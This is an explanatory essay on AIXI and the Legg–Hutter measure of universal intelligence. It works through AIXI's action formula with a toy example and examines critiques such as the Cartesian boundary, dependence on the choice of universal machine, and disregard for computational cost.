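# Is AIXI Intelligent? An All-Powerful Ideal Agent and the Definition of Intelligence

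## The charge against AIXI and how the agent works

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts without knowledge of its surroundings, learns from what it observes, and chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the Swiss institute IDSIA, built it by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction with decision theory. Solomonoff's theory treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the data, and decision theory finds the best plan once the probabilities are known. No computer can run AIXI, but it serves as an ideal for comparing real systems and as a proposed definition of intelligence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) claims there are "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

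Hutter has kept to that view. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) wrote that AIXI provably maximises a formal measure of intelligence and so could be called the most intelligent agent. The abstract of a November 2024 talk, included in his publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, still presents the theory as describing the ultimate artificial superintelligence.

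Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory and dangers of AI, disagreed in a sentence that people still quote. In Yudkowsky (2008), *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he wrote of AIXI that "for a mind of infinite power, it's awfully stupid", because the "poor thing can't even recognize itself in a mirror". The essay appeared on 25 June 2008, according to MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a notice that later reopened it for discussion on the forum LessWrong.

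Yudkowsky makes the remark as an aside while discussing how varied possible minds are. He maps all possible minds as a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot within an ellipse of transhuman minds, which are cleverer but still people as humans understand people. That ellipse lies within a larger volume of posthuman minds. The whole sphere sits within a larger space of optimisation processes, which also includes natural selection. He then asks whether anything outside the sphere is as powerful as a human civilisation, yet still not something people would recognise as a mind. He suggests that AIXI is "arguably" an example, but leaves the argument for another time.

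Shane Legg, whose doctoral thesis of the same year investigated a measure of intelligence based on Hutter's theory, asked in the comments under the essay whether anyone had proved this. He wrote that intuitions about machines like AIXI very often turn out wrong. Yudkowsky pointed him to an older mailing-list discussion called "breaking AIXI-tl". AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of the agent, which considers only programs of length at most *l* that run for at most *t* steps per cycle. Yudkowsky said his argument was about as formal as Legg's attempted proof that friendly AI was impossible, which Yudkowsky said he had refuted. Legg conceded that his proof had failed, added that it had not been formal either, and thought there was a lesson in that. He guessed that somebody could break AIXItl. He was "pretty sure" one could break AIXI itself in some senses, but he did not know whether those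 senses were meaningful. He would take "awfully stupid" as an opinion until he saw a proof.

The remark is not a claim that AIXI is bad at solving problems. Yudkowsky (2015) wrote an encyclopedia entry on AIXI, with a subtitle about getting an evil superintelligence from unlimited computing power and one page of code. In the LessWrong version of the entry, *AIXI*, Yudkowsky and Muhia estimate that the agent could, to a first approximation, figure out every ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilisation could solve. They add that if it existed, it "could tear apart a god like tinfoil". Yudkowsky may have changed his mind since then, but the two remarks are compatible if "stupid" refers to a specific incapacity that an enormously competent agent could still have.

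### What the remark bundles together

Three complaints hide in the sentence, and a reader can accept any of them without the others.

"Infinite power" refers to AIXI's need for unlimited computation, which Hutter calls the major drawback of the model. He describes AIXI as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can produce better and better approximations to its choices without ever being sure that it has reached them. This rules out an implementation. It is a serious objection to AIXI as a design for a machine but a weaker one to AIXI as a definition of intelligence, since the definition could still be right about which choices are intelligent even if nothing can compute them. Yudkowsky and Muhia compare AIXI to a perfect rolling sphere, an unrealistic case that one must be able to picture before dealing with messier ones.

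The mirror represents the complaint that AIXI cannot identify itself. Taken literally, the complaint is doubtful. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay proposed connecting AIXI to a webcam facing a mirror and rewarding it if and only if it printed "I recognize myself" on a screen. AIXI would eventually learn to print the words every time, though perhaps slowly. If the charge has force, it must therefore concern something other than producing the right response to a reflection. Yudkowsky's own version was the clone game of 2003, in which an agent does well only by cooperating with an exact copy of itself. This is a harder test, because the agent must connect what the copy will do with what it is about to do itself.

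The last complaint, expressed in the contrast between "infinite power" and "awfully stupid", is that power is different from intelligence. Many people would hesitate to call an agent clever if it found the right answer by checking every possibility. Whether they are right depends on whether a definition of intelligence should count efficiency, meaning results relative to the resources used. AIXI ranks highest on the Legg–Hutter score, which counts only results. The score adds up the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

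AIXItl is computable, so the first complaint does not apply to it. But the LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* directs the second mainly at computable approximations, because a machine running AIXItl would be a physical object inside the world it was trying to learn about. Seeing what AIXI can and cannot represent about itself requires going through its definition.

### Agent, environment, percept, reward

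Hutter begins with an agent model that assumes nothing about intelligence. An agent interacts with an environment in cycles, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, the environment reacts, and the agent receives a percept. The environment can be anything the agent interacts with, such as a chess opponent, a maze, a stock exchange or the physical universe.

A percept consists of an observation, which is ordinary input such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. In the simplest case, the reward is either 1, which Hutter interprets as "good" or "correct", or 0, which means "bad" or "error". The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards over its lifetime, a fixed and finite number of cycles m. Hutter keeps m finite because an infinite sum of rewards might have no definite value.

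Without the reward, the agent and the environment would be perfectly symmetrical, since each takes the other's output as input and produces its own output from it. Hutter breaks the symmetry because humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong, "not the other way round".

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history of actions and percepts. "Press left until a 0 comes, then press right for ever" and the best possible strategy for chess are both policies. If the environment is fully known, and there are finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, then there are finitely many ways to behave, and one can find the best policy by checking them all. Hutter readily admits that this is unremarkable, since the assumption of a completely known environment "has trivialized everything".

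Chance adds little difficulty as long as the probabilities are known. Hutter writes μ for the true probability distribution over environments and defines the best agent, which he calls the AIμ model, as the one whose policy maximises the μ-expected total reward. In practice, nobody knows μ, so AIXI replaces it with a universal distribution that Hutter writes as ξ, the Greek letter xi. The name AIXI is AIξ spelled out.

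Hutter has another reason for treating this case as central. With unlimited computing power, playing perfect chess becomes trivial, because one can search the whole tree of moves. Driving a car or surviving in nature would not become trivial, because nobody has precisely specified those problems, and more computing power alone can't solve an unspecified problem. Hutter offers AIXI primarily as a definition of the AI problem, and as a solution only in the sense that the definition specifies an agent.

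AIXI's definition assumes only that some program could generate the environment's behaviour. Many standard algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, assume what Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call an ergodic Markov decision process. In such an environment, the next percept depends only on the present state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. AIXI assumes neither property, so the next percept may depend on the entire past, and a single mistake may make any further reward impossible.

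### Every program as a hypothesis

Each of AIXI's hypotheses about its environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. AIXI compares these programs' simplicity by their length, which depends on the machine that runs them.

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. Alan Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other machine, given a description of that machine as part of its input. For any particular universal machine U, every program has a definite length ℓ, the number of bits needed to write it for U. A program that always prints 1 is much shorter than one that simulates the weather over the North Atlantic.

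The Solomonoff prior gives a program of ℓ bits the starting weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is the chance that the machine's program tape, if filled by coin tosses, begins with that program. The chance is 1 in 1,024 for a particular 10-bit program and 1 in 2,048 for a particular 11-bit program. By convention, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights of all the infinitely many programs add up to no more than 1, and one can treat them as probabilities.

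Hutter likes to present this as a combination of old ideas. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, so the prior gives every program some weight. William of Ockham preferred the simplest hypothesis, so shorter programs get more weight. Bayes's rule then adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicted the percepts that arrived. A deterministic program keeps its weight if it printed the percept that arrived and is permanently eliminated if it printed anything else. The remaining programs predict the next percept by a weighted vote.

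When the task is pure prediction, without actions, and the data come from a 20-bit program, the predictor gives the actual next symbol a probability of one half or lower at most 20 times over an infinite sequence. It needs no information about the source beforehand. The 20-bit program never makes a mistake, so it always survives, and the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below 2<sup>−20</sup>. That total starts at 1 or less, and at least half of it disappears each time the vote gives the actual symbol a probability of one half or lower, so this can happen at most 20 times.

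Where chance plays a part, Solomonoff's theorem gives the corresponding guarantee. Let μ be the true distribution and K(μ) the length of the shortest program that computes it, a quantity known as its Kolmogorov complexity. For a sequence of binary symbols, the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities, taken over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

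$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

The differences have a finite sum over infinitely many predictions, so they must approach zero. Hutter concludes that it is "fair to say" that sequence prediction has a universally optimal solution, provided that μ is computable. The argument does not apply to a source that no program can describe, even using random numbers, because no surviving program guarantees a minimum total weight.

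The choice of universal machine looks arbitrary, but for prediction it is fairly harmless. If a second machine can run the first machine's programs through a 100-bit translator, then no program needs more than 100 extra bits on the second machine, and the bound on the number of errors grows by at most 100. This constant may be large enough to matter in practice, but it does not grow with the data. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that this guarantee does not extend to agents. Such results, which they call invariance theorems, exist for Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictor, but none is known for AIXI.

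Part of the reason is that an agent sees only the results of the actions it took, whereas a passive predictor sees the same data whatever it predicts. The guarantee covers the agent's predictions for the sequence of actions it took. The agent may stay wrong forever about actions it never tried, because it never sees evidence that would correct it.

### The action formula

AIXI's choice in cycle k fits on one line:

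$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here a stands for an action, o for an observation and r for a reward, each numbered by cycle. U is the universal machine, q a program, ℓ(q) its length, and m the last cycle of the agent's life. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

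The sum at the far right applies the Solomonoff prior. It adds up the weights of all programs q that print exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub> when U runs them with the actions a₁ to a<sub>m</sub> as input. The actions and percepts up to cycle k−1 are already fixed, so any program that would have printed a different past is excluded, which is how AIXI learns. From cycle k onwards, the formula goes through imagined actions and percepts, and the sum gives the weight of the evidence for each imagined future.

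The square bracket holds the rewards still to come in that future. Past rewards do not appear, because no choice can now affect them.

Sums and maxima alternate to the left of the bracket, one pair for each remaining cycle. Each sum over o and r takes a weighted average over the percepts that might arrive, and each maximum over a picks the best action. The maximum for the last action stands to the right of the sums over all earlier percepts, so AIXI works out a best last action separately for every way the intervening cycles might go. The plan it evaluates is a tree of conditional choices, in which the action after this one depends on whether a 1 or a 0 arrives. The present choice therefore already takes future learning into account. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, and it will try an unfamiliar action exactly when the expected benefit of the information outweighs the expected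 loss of reward.

The "arg max" at the far left returns the action with the highest value, while the other maxima return the value itself. AIXI performs that action, receives the real percept, adds both to its history, and evaluates the whole expression again for cycle k+1.

The weights in the formula do not need to be rescaled to add up to 1, because dividing them all by the same number does not change which action scores highest. The formula also tacitly assumes that a program prints its percept for a cycle before it reads the next action. Hutter enforces this order by requiring each side to write a symbol before the other can read it, so no environment among the hypotheses can react to the agent's future actions.

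### Three programs and two steps

In a toy example of this procedure, the agent has two buttons, left and right, and lives for two cycles. Each percept is only a reward, 0 or 1. Suppose the agent considers just three of the infinitely many programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total | Left in step 1 | Left in step 2 | Right in either step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/11 | pays 1 | pays 1 | pays 0 |
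| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 2/11 | pays 0 | pays 0 | pays 1 |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/11 | pays 1 | pays 0 | pays 0 |

The weights are 8/64, 2/64 and 1/64, and dividing each by their total, 11/64, gives the shares in the fourth column. C is longer than A because it needs extra bits to make an exception after the first step.

Suppose AIXI presses left first. Under A and C the reward is 1, and their joint share is 9/11, so the expected first reward is 9/11. What it does next depends on what it sees. If the reward is 1, B is out. A and C remain in the proportion 8 to 1, so A now has a share of 8/9 and C has 1/9. Pressing left again is then worth 8/9, and pressing right is worth nothing. If the first reward is 0, only B is left, and pressing right is sure to pay 1. The value of starting with left is

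$$\frac{9}{11}+\frac{9}{11}\cdot\frac{8}{9}+\frac{2}{11}\cdot 1=\frac{19}{11}.$$

Suppose instead that it presses right first. Only B pays, so the expected first reward is 2/11. If the reward comes, B is certain and right will pay again. If it does not, A and C remain, and left is the better second move. It pays under A but no longer under C, which rewarded left in the first step only. Starting with right is therefore worth

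$$\frac{2}{11}+\frac{2}{11}\cdot 1+\frac{9}{11}\cdot\frac{8}{9}=\frac{12}{11}.$$

AIXI presses left. The formula itself, which works with the raw weights, yields 19/64 against 12/64 and the same decision.

An agent that had to commit in advance to pressing left twice could expect 9/11 + 8/11 = 17/11, rather than 19/11. The extra 2/11 comes from being able to switch after seeing a 0, which the alternation of sums and maxima takes into account.

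The claim for AIXI is that its choice is the best available given its prior, but AIXI can still be wrong about the world. If B is the true environment, AIXI presses left, gets 0, switches, and ends with one unit of reward, where an agent that already knew the truth would have collected two. The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. On a different machine, A might take 5 bits and B 3. The same calculation then gives 18/11 for starting with right and 13/11 for starting with left, so AIXI would press right first. The consequences are mild in this toy world because one press of either button distinguishes B from the other two environments, and the agent can switch afterwards. In a world with irreversible actions, there is no such limit on the damage, and Leike and Hutter discuss unlucky choices of machine that cause AIXI to misbehave drastically.

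The same logic applies to all programs as to three, but the calculation is no longer feasible. Some of the infinitely many programs run for a very long time before printing anything, others never print anything, and there is no general procedure for telling which are which. AIXI is defined as if the complete sum were already known.

### What no hypothesis contains

In the toy case, each of the three programs has an entry for left and an entry for right at every step, but none has an entry for which button the agent will press. The same is true of every program q in the full formula. The programs receive the actions a₁ to a<sub>m</sub> as inputs, and the row of maxima outside the programs selects those actions. AIXI therefore predicts percepts given its actions, but no hypothesis it considers includes the process that picks them.

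Hutter describes the same division in mechanical terms. Agent and environment are two machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a private work tape for its calculations, and the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, meaning only that the two are coupled in this way. AIXI is not embedded in the sense used in later discussions, where an embedded agent is a physical part of the world it acts on, with its memory and calculations made of the same stuff as everything else.

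Critics call this division the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that the mind is a substance separate from the physical world. They mean the assumption that the agent computes outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. The LessWrong Wiki describes the boundary as a barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can pass through.

The formula implies that AIXI learns nothing about the world from its own choices. After it has pressed left, and before the reward arrives, the shares of A, B and C are still 8/11, 2/11 and 1/11, because all three programs accept either button as input and none made the press more or less likely. A person who notices herself reaching for a third drink may learn something about her health. AIXI cannot make this kind of inference, because none of its hypotheses includes a cause for its actions.

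The other consequence is that, in computing the maxima for later cycles, AIXI assumes it will still be running the same calculation on an intact record of everything it has seen. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that even a perfect sensor pointed at the machine's own memory would not remove this assumption. AIXI could predict the sensor's readings, but it would still treat its future actions as the outcome of updating on its present memories. The notion that those actions depend on a changeable, material object "isn't even in its hypothesis space". In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Soares (2014) considers, as a possible repair, connecting the output of AIXItl to its own source code so that its actions could rewrite it, but observes that the resulting formalism is no longer AIXItl.

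Despite the boundary, a program q can contain a room with a mirror, a robot that raises its arm whenever the agent outputs "raise arm", and a box of warm electronics inside the robot. If the reflection moves in step with the commands, programs with that regularity will survive, and AIXI will predict the reflection as well as anyone could. But no program can make the electronics the source of the commands. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's essay asked what would happen if AIXI accidentally bashed its own brains out before it tried the mirror. AIXI's closest hypothesis to that event is a world in which, from a certain moment on, every percept is blank and every reward is 0, whatever AIXI does.

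## Why one formal measure ranks AIXI highest

No agent has a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI, even though AIXI has no hypothesis in which its own machinery can break. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) presents the score as an exact version of what experts already mean by intelligence. AIXI's top score is evidence of its intelligence only if the score accurately captures that meaning.

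### From ten definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter start with ten definitions of intelligence that they think share a perspective. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote of good sense and of adapting to circumstances. David Wechsler, who wrote a later family of tests, described acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life. Each definition describes an individual who deals with something external and succeeds at some goal. The stress on learning also implies that the individual does not know the situation beforehand. Legg and Hutter summarize this shared view in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

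The choice of these ten definitions partly explains why the measure ranks AIXI highest. Elsewhere in the paper, Legg and Hutter list definitions that include efficient use of time or computation as part of intelligence, but they reject that part.

Turning the sentence into mathematics requires an exact counterpart for each of its terms. The agent is any rule that gives probabilities for the next action after every possible history. The rule can produce these probabilities in any way, so a program, an uncomputable function and a human pushing buttons all qualify. The goal is reward, because nobody can explain the test to an arbitrary program. Animal trainers use food for the same reason. The environments are all those whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They can involve chance, since a program can state the odds of a coin toss without being able to predict the result.

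Success is the expected total reward, which could be infinite because the agent has no fixed lifetime. The usual remedy is to shrink rewards by a fixed factor for each cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever the factor, some tasks require planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.

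The measure must also combine infinitely many results. It cannot weight them equally, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, which they say ordinary intelligence tests already use. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person says 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, where "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. An intelligent player has learned to say "Yes" by the thirteenth note, but the questioner had planned all along to shoot him for that answer. A dim player who said "No" would have lived. A fair measure therefore has to credit good guesses on average, even though they sometimes fail.

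The result is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here π is the agent's policy and E is the set of admitted environments. V is the expected total reward of π in the environment μ. K(μ) is again the length of the shortest program for μ on a chosen universal machine, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The weight depends on how complex the environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. For example, a very complex environment has a small weight even if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

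Legg and Hutter check the formula against simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment but fails in most of the simple ones, so it scores very low. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher. An agent that also looks two rewards ahead scores higher still, because it will climb a playground slide without immediate reward to get the reward of sliding down. These arguments are informal, since nobody can compute K exactly, but they rank the agents in the order most people would expect.

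Occam's razor is the most contestable part of the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the razor as the basis for the definition. Some unequal weighting seems necessary, because "no free lunch" theorems show that no method beats another when every problem counts equally. Some critics cite these theorems against any universal measure. Legg and Hutter reply correctly that their measure does not count problems equally, but this means that the ranking exists only because of the weights.

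### Why AIXI comes first

The toy world with two buttons shows why AIXI wins. Its three programs A, B and C had weights 8/64, 2/64 and 1/64 on the original machine, here called U. On the alternative machine, here called W, A and B exchange lengths, so the weights are 2/64, 8/64 and 1/64. To score a policy, multiply the reward it collects in each environment by that environment's weight, and add. (The rewards can total 2 here. Halving them all would respect the limit of 1 and leave the order unchanged.)

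| Policy | Reward in A, B, C | Score on U | Score on W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then switch if it paid nothing | 2, 1, 1 | 19/64 | 13/64 |
| Right, then switch if it paid nothing | 1, 2, 0 | 12/64 | 18/64 |
| Always right | 0, 2, 0 | 4/64 | 16/64 |

The 19/64 in the top row is also what AIXI's formula gave for starting with left. AIXI averages over the environments first and then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, while the score finds a fixed policy's reward in each environment and then averages. Both calculations produce the same sum for a given policy, so the policy that maximises one maximises the other. This proves that AIXI gets the highest score, provided that AIXI and the score use the same universal machine and weights.

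AIXI ranks highest because of how the score is defined. Legg and Hutter say the score derives from an "intelligence order relation" in Hutter's earlier work, which he constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses the score to place human-level and superhuman AI on one continuous scale, also notes that AIXI maximises it "per definition". This is a legitimate way to define a measure, but someone who doubts that AIXI is intelligent can also doubt that the score measures intelligence. The highest average score also doesn't mean that AIXI does best in every environment, and Bill Hibbard described one built to defeat it.

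Legg and Hutter's independent support for the score therefore consists of its link to the informal definitions, the plausible order in which it ranks the simple agents, and some further theorems about AIXI's performance, though later work found problems with those theorems.

### Why the score ignores the cost of computing

Anyone who thinks that AIXI is powerful but stupid will probably object that the score does not depend on how much computation an agent needs. Legg and Hutter called resource limits in a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If physics limits every agent's resources, the definition need not mention them. If physics does not, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that people do not normally divide intelligence by resources. If a rat learned and solved problems as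 well as a human, its smaller brain would not make it count as more intelligent than the human.

Legg and Hutter respond in the same way to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes for intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They "simply do not care" whether an agent is clever inside or absurdly inefficient, so long as it succeeds across a huge range of problems. They give a similar answer to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols that he does not understand. They argue that the score already includes understanding if it improves performance in some well-defined situation, and they see no practical reason to care about it if it never does. They treat consciousness the same way.

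The rat is a good argument against ranking agents by results per unit of computation. It is weaker against the view that some ways of getting results involve no intelligence, and Legg and Hutter are less settled on that point in their own text than in their reply. When they discuss how fast an agent should learn, they remark that solving a problem in the very long run "might not require much intelligence at all", since one could try a vast number of solutions. The score penalises that kind of trial and error, because each failed attempt uses up a cycle in which the agent might have earned reward. It does not penalise an agent that tries the same solutions internally between cycles, which is where AIXI does all its searching. Rival definitions that count this search against an agent would not rank AIXI the same way.

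### A machine on which AIXI never explores

In the table, the policy that ranks first on U ranks last on W, behind an agent that always presses right. Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could reorder agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but had no rule for choosing a machine. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be severe.

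Their milder construction is the *indifference prior*. Suppose AIXI will live for m cycles and has two actions, 0 and 1. The prior uses a machine that reads the first m bits of every program as a list of instructions, one per cycle. A 1 flips the agent's action and a 0 leaves it unchanged. All the lists are equally long, so they have equal weight. For any world in which action 1 is rewarded, there is therefore an equally weighted world in which action 0 is rewarded, and the same holds for every sequence of actions. The predicted percepts, summed over all the lists, no longer depend on what the agent does. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

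The *dogmatic prior* does more damage. It is built around an arbitrary computable policy, such as "do nothing", and an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of all programs as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent deviates, the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The prior comes from choosing a machine that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

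While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts with the same probabilities, so no evidence can shift their shares from 100/101 and 1/101. If AIXI disobeys, it expects no reward from the threatening environment and at most the maximum future reward, which Leike and Hutter scale to 1, from the ordinary mixture. Weighted by their shares, disobedience is worth at most 1/101, which is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys if the policy's expected reward under the ordinary mixture is more than 0.01. The same calculation applies in each later cycle. AIXI could refute the threat by disobeying once, but it has no reason to take the risk while the expected reward for obeying stays above 0.01.

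This AIXI follows the rules of probability and maximises its expected reward at every step, but it may still do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter consider the task of predicting a sequence of bits, with one unit of reward for each correct guess. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and earns a third of the possible reward, while random guessing would earn half. The threat fails only if the agent values nothing beyond the next reward, because later losses cannot then deter it.

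An AIXI with a suitable dogma can come as close as one likes to the lowest possible score on the ordinary machine, a result Leike and Hutter title "Some AIXIs are Stupid". The ordinary AIXI also scores almost 0 if the measure gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to maximum reward for ever. Some other policy then scores almost 1. Since any computable policy can serve as the dogma, any computable policy, including "do nothing", comes very close to the top score on some machine.

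Leike and Hutter also prove that, even on the ordinary machine, some computable policy scores as close to AIXI as one likes. Like Block's table, this policy looks up its actions. A finite table stores AIXI's first k actions for every possible history, and afterwards the policy repeats one arbitrary action. Leike and Hutter discount later rewards, so for large k the remaining rewards are too small to matter. Nobody knows how to fill in such a table, but it exists, and the policy that uses it scores just below AIXI.

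### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, so the property does not set AIXI apart, even though it holds on every universal machine and seems immune to the problem of bad priors.

Pareto optimality over all computable environments doesn't distinguish one policy from another, because every policy has it, even "always press left." Any different policy must press right after some history where "always press left" presses left. Some program reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is left and 0 forever if it is right. The program needs to contain only a finite history and one action, so it is a computable environment. The other policy does worse there,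 so it doesn't dominate "always press left." The same construction works for any two different policies.

Legg and Hutter cited another guarantee for AIXI, a theorem that it approaches the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. But the theorem requires a class of environments in which one policy eventually does as well as possible everywhere, and no policy can do this in the class of all computable environments. A policy can approach the best value there on average over time. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does so by adding deliberate exploration to AIXI's method, but AIXI itself does not. Leike and Hutter doubt that this makes BayesExp the better agent, because it must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it can meet the standard by walking into a trap and then behaving optimally inside.

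Whichever machine is used, AIXI is still guaranteed to predict accurately along the course it actually follows. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of machine, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Hutter, who proposed AIXI, therefore coauthored the strongest objection to the claim that it is the most intelligent agent possible.

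The objection shows that universality alone guarantees nothing, but not that AIXI behaves badly on a machine that anyone would choose in good faith, though it is hard to say which machines those are.

### Attempts to choose the machine

*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in the mathematics of program length as relying only on theorems that hold for every universal machine. Hardly any of the Legg–Hutter ranking holds for every universal machine. Whenever two policies act differently after the same history, one can choose a machine that gives almost all the weight to an environment that leads to that history and then rewards only one of them, so either policy can rank higher depending on the machine.

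A stricter definition of "universal" does not rule out the indifference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) distinguishes three definitions. In the weakest, the machine can produce every output. In a stronger one, it gives every output at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any rival machine gives it. In the strongest, for every other machine, some prefix makes this one behave exactly like it. The indifference machine meets even the strongest definition, because a prefix of m zeros leaves all the actions unchanged and turns it back into the ordinary machine.

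Another proposal is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some reference machine, in both directions. The indifference machine may need m extra bits to run ordinary programs, so this requirement excludes it when m is large. But the requirement doesn't exclude a dogmatic machine with a simple policy. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, ordinary programs need at most 7 extra bits on the dogmatic machine when ε is 0.01, and the translator in the other direction is short if the policy is easy to describe. Leike and Hutter make a more basic objection, that the requirement only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. Markus Müller tried to do without a reference machine by asking how likely universal machines are to simulate one another and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

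A *symmetric* prior partly solves this problem. Leike and Hutter mention an idea from Legg and Joel Veness, which is to choose the prior so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. One way to do this is to pair every environment with a twin of equal weight in which good and bad rewards are swapped. A policy that ignores its rewards, such as "do nothing", then gains in one twin exactly what it loses in the other, so it scores the same as the random agent and can no longer rank highest. However, many universal Turing machines give priors that meet this condition, and those priors may rank the remaining policies differently.

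The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). It includes only questions to which no program of comparable length gives a different answer, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) revives the test with a language model as the reference machine, set to give the same output whenever it gets the same input. The paper also points out that the difference between two machines can be as large as an entire interpreter, the program that lets one run the other's code. A language model presumably has short descriptions for the things people write about, which may suit a test for human purposes but doesn't make the measure neutral. The C-test also doesn't measure action, since the person or program taking it only continues or completes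 a sequence.

### Bennett's computational dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the trouble over machines comes from a mistake about minds. Descartes thought that mental events caused physical ones through the pineal gland. In Bennett's view, AI researchers have replaced the mind with software, the body with hardware and the gland with an interpreter. If f₁ is a program, f₂ is whatever interprets it and f₃ is the world in which it acts, then what happens is f₃(f₂(f₁)), and a claim about how well f₁ performs means nothing until someone specifies f₂. He calls such claims subjective and cites Leike and Hutter's results to show this.

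Bennett's alternative treats cognition as part of the environment. A system has a finite vocabulary of facts that its physical make-up can express. A task is a set of inputs together with the outputs that count as correct. His learner favours the weakest policy that fits, meaning the one that rules out the fewest possibilities, whereas AIXI favours the shortest hypothesis that fits. He argues that a policy's weakness depends on what the policy does, not on how it is written down. He also claims that no other preference would let a learner succeed with fewer examples when all tasks are equally likely.

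The best reply starts from Legg and Hutter's definition of an agent as a rule from histories to actions. Such a rule is not software and needs no interpreter. If a silicon chip and a clerk with a pencil take the same actions given the same histories, they are the same agent and get the same score. The universal machine in the score determines how much each environment counts. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior is therefore a different rule, based on different starting beliefs, and not a good program running on hardware that misreads it. Leike and Hutter's results show that the score depends on a prior, which is a serious problem, but not the mind–body problem that Bennett takes it for. His own bound also depends on choices, since it holds for a fixed vocabulary and assumes that every task the vocabulary can express is equally likely.

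This reply answers only part of the objection. Something physical has to carry out the rule, and the score assumes that it always will, without delay or breakdown. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) drops that assumption. It replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight and a result between 0 and 1, and scores an algorithm together with the hardware that runs it. This removes the dependence on a universal machine, but the tester now has to choose the tasks and weights. AIXI gets no score on this version because no hardware can run it.

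## What follows from AIXI being uncomputable

No hardware can run AIXI because no procedure can finish the sum of program weights in its formula. A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print the right percept at the next step or never print again. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs eventually stop, and the same reasoning shows that none can determine which ones eventually print.

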